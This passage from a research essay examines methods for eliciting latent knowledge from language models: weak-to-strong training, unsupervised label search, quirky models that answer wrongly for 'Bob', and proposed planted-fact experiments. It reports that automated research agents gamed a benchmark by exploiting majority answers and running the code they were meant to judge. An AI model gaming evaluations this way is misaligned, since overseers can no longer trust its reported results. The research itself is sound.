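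A model at its ceiling would gain nothing from the identity or the procedure, but it could still gain from new facts, because a ceiling limits only what the model can do with what it already knows. This experiment therefore can't separate the ceiling explanation (Model 1) from the missing-knowledge explanation (Model 2) without a test of whether typical writers know the facts.

Supplying a fact can give away too much of the answer. Anyone told that metronidazole slows the breakdown of warfarin can guess that the combination is risky, so a model may answer better with this fact without using medical judgment. The same problem arose when a full solution helped Claude grade Olympiad answers. It would be better to choose questions that need two or three facts and supply only one.

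A procedure also gives the model more text in which to work out an answer, which may be why Claude was better at judging answers after explaining the topic. To control for this, researchers could have the model write or read neutral text of the same length after the question. If the neutral text helps as much as the procedure, the model needed more computation rather than the instructions themselves.

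### Training on a few correct answers

One experiment is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on correct answers to example questions. If the model already has the relevant knowledge, a few dozen examples might be enough to bring it out, and accuracy should also improve on questions about unrelated facts. If the model has to learn the knowledge from the examples, accuracy should rise slowly and mostly on similar questions.

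Researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 correct answers in one subject, then test each copy on that subject and on others. Model 3 and Model 4 should improve quickly, as Alpaca did on unrelated misconceptions. Model 1 and Model 2 should improve only as the training teaches them something new.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives some mathematical support for this reasoning. In a simplified network, the number of examples needed to bring out a feature grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in which the network has already learned relevant features. If the network hasn't already learned relevant features, the number also grows with the dimension of the whole space, which can be much larger than s.

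But a fast gain doesn't have to come from hidden facts, because a few labels can also correct a threshold or teach the model that "no" is usually the right answer on a particular test. The new questions should therefore have a different mix of right answers. The researchers should also train a copy of the model on random labels, because even those show it what the task looks like.

### Learning from a weak teacher

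In a well-known set of experiments, the training labels were deliberately poor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models that know more than they do. They used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The small model labelled a set of questions, making many mistakes, and a much larger base model learned from those labels. They then calculated:

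gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% after learning from it, and the student would score 80% with correct labels, then the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that only copied the teacher, like the human simulator in the diamond example, would recover none of it.

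In Burns and colleagues' experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, the students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels.

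Other tasks were harder. On chess puzzles, the students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was closer to them in strength. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred.

These results are good evidence that a model can have knowledge its teacher lacks, and that even faulty labels can bring some of it out. But the students also copied some of the teachers' mistakes. They often agreed with a teacher more than they would have by matching only its correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

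Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. Language models have had much more practice predicting people than predicting small models, so they may copy human mistakes more easily. The training text also probably contained good answers to similar questions, which could make that knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

The study also suggests that a probe might underestimate I, here by ten points. On a selection of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels scored 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels scored 82%. The probe scored 78% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak teacher's labels before training it.

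In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% in five days.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But adapting one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy by only half a point, which was within the noise.

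The agents also found shortcuts that did not depend on what the student knew. One used the fact that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries, but similar shortcuts in a persona experiment could easily make a model seem to have hidden knowledge.

### Learning without a teacher

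Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the teacher altogether. Their method searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the base model. It gives each set a score:

score = α × Σ log Pr(label | its question and all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the model's most likely label, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

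They then trained or prompted Llama 3 models with the resulting labels:

| Task | Labels from people or an answer key | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

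For the choice between replies, the first column uses crowdworkers' labels, and the search did better than those labels. Wen and colleagues also randomly changed an answer key until it was only as accurate as the labels from the search, and the model learned less from the altered key. So the labels from the search probably helped because they matched a concept the model already had.

The method can't find a concept the model lacks or doesn't connect with the task. It did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun.

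Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The blogger task comes closest to the invented table because it also has human scores. Five annotators labelled 100 pairs of posts and were right 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The base model scored about 65% by default and about 80% with labels from the search. It looked a lot like Model 4, with knowledge well beyond most people's that was mostly missing from its default answers.

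A later study makes that much less clear. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored about 75% by default and about 78% with many correct examples in the prompt. These scores make it look like Model 1, which is near its ceiling and well above typical writers.

It isn't clear why the results differ, but the prompt's format may be part of the reason. The original prompts ended with a space, which is unusual in the text Llama models learn from unless a number follows. When "The capital of France is" ended with a space, the model continued with "1300KM from Spain". A single space can therefore make a model seem to have unexpressed knowledge.

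Shrivastava and colleagues also found that examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between the plain prompt and a prompt with many correctly labeled examples, so much of the original gain may have come from showing the model what the task was. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions had also used information from the answer key. When they tried to reproduce the search on the task of choosing between replies, the labels' accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

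One of their results fits the distinction between fast and slow gains quite well. On the mathematics and reply tasks, simple methods that used no correct labels did nearly as well as fine-tuning on fewer than 3,000 correct labels. Fine-tuning on more than ten times as many correct labels added about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The first gain looks like elicitation and the later 10 points more like teaching, though some of those points may also come from knowledge that was harder to elicit.

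Labels that fit together well may also describe something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), Llama models chose between right and wrong solutions to maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When the task was judging whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

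*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that such methods work when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. If a model has learned a widespread misconception very consistently, a search for consistent labels could easily find it. Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure might go unnoticed where there are no correct answers to compare with.

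### Planting knowledge under an expert's name

In all the experiments so far, researchers have to infer what a model has learned. They could avoid this by planting the knowledge themselves.

One experiment would use 3,000 facts about invented medicines. A third would appear only in articles by named pharmacologists, while forum posts by other people would give wrong answers to the same questions. Another third would appear correctly in everyone's writing. Researchers would leave out the rest to measure how often the model guesses right. They would train a base model on this material mixed with ordinary text, post-train it on unrelated questions, and then ask it about the medicines in several ways.

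| What brings out the facts that only experts wrote | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The plain question | The model already answers like an expert by default |
| "You are an expert in pharmacology" | Personas can retrieve expert knowledge when there is some to retrieve |
| Only the name of one of the authors | A general expert persona is too vague |
| Only a probe | The model has the knowledge but doesn't express it |
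| Nothing | The model probably didn't learn the facts |

If the general persona worked here, its weak effect on ordinary tests would be better evidence that the models tested were already answering about as well as they could. The researchers could also vary how many of the expert articles name their author, from all to one in ten. Many experts never mention their qualifications in real text, so we couldn't conclude much about ordinary models from a persona that works only when every article is signed.

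The nearest precedent is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks to make 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 24 = 65.

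Mallen and colleagues then trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%, an AUC of about 0.79. On that test, probes that had learned Bob's answers averaged an AUC of 0.53, and probes that had learned the correct answers with Alice averaged 0.87.

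The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one. But finding the right answer without labels was much harder. Two methods that tried this, using all the examples, recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

For these models, "Alice" works like an expert persona with a very large effect, which shows that a name in a prompt can control whether a model answers correctly. However, the fine-tuning tied each name directly to a kind of answer, and ordinary text rarely connects "expert in physics" with correct answers so consistently. The fine-tuning also trained the models to give both kinds of answer on the same task, whereas the planted facts would be new and come from only one group of authors.

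*MechELK* (2026) also uses quirky models, and its tests include 1,200 factual questions for them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. If that works reliably, it would suggest that a persona can elicit knowledge well when developers train the model to use it, even if an untrained persona does little.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that used only the model's outputs could recover the word, as could methods that examined the model's internals.

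None of these studies trains a model on new facts attributed to a named expert and then tests whether the model recalls them when given a general expert persona. The results of such an experiment might not apply to facts learned throughout pretraining, since a model may store facts from brief extra training differently. Training a small model from scratch would avoid this problem, but a small model may respond to personas differently from a large one.

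### Who can run the experiments, and on which questions

| Experiment | Access it needs | Can it use questions whose answers become known later? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure D, P, E and I together | Internal activations for I, outputs for the rest | Yes, if the probe learns from questions already settled |
| Compare base and post-trained versions | Outputs from both versions | Yes |
| Add an identity, a procedure or facts | Outputs only | Yes, if the added facts are known at the time |
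| Fine-tune on a few correct answers | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes, with settled questions for training |
| Plant knowledge under an expert's name | Weights | No, because the researchers invent the answers |

Outside researchers could already compare prompts that supply an identity, a procedure or facts on the leading closed models. Usually, only the developers can read those models' activations or test their base versions. Researchers could run all five experiments on open-weight models, though planting knowledge in a large one would be expensive.

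Questions about the future, such as whether inflation will be above 3% next year, are useful because their answers can't be in the training text. The researchers would record every answer and probe score before the outcome is known, and have people forecast the same events to measure W. They would also have to choose the personas and thresholds in advance.

Chance limits how well anyone can do on such questions. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, even a forecaster who always picks the likelier outcome will be right only about 70% of the time. D, P, E and I could then all be near 70% with no room for a persona to help, so the researchers would also need to know how well the best human forecasters did.
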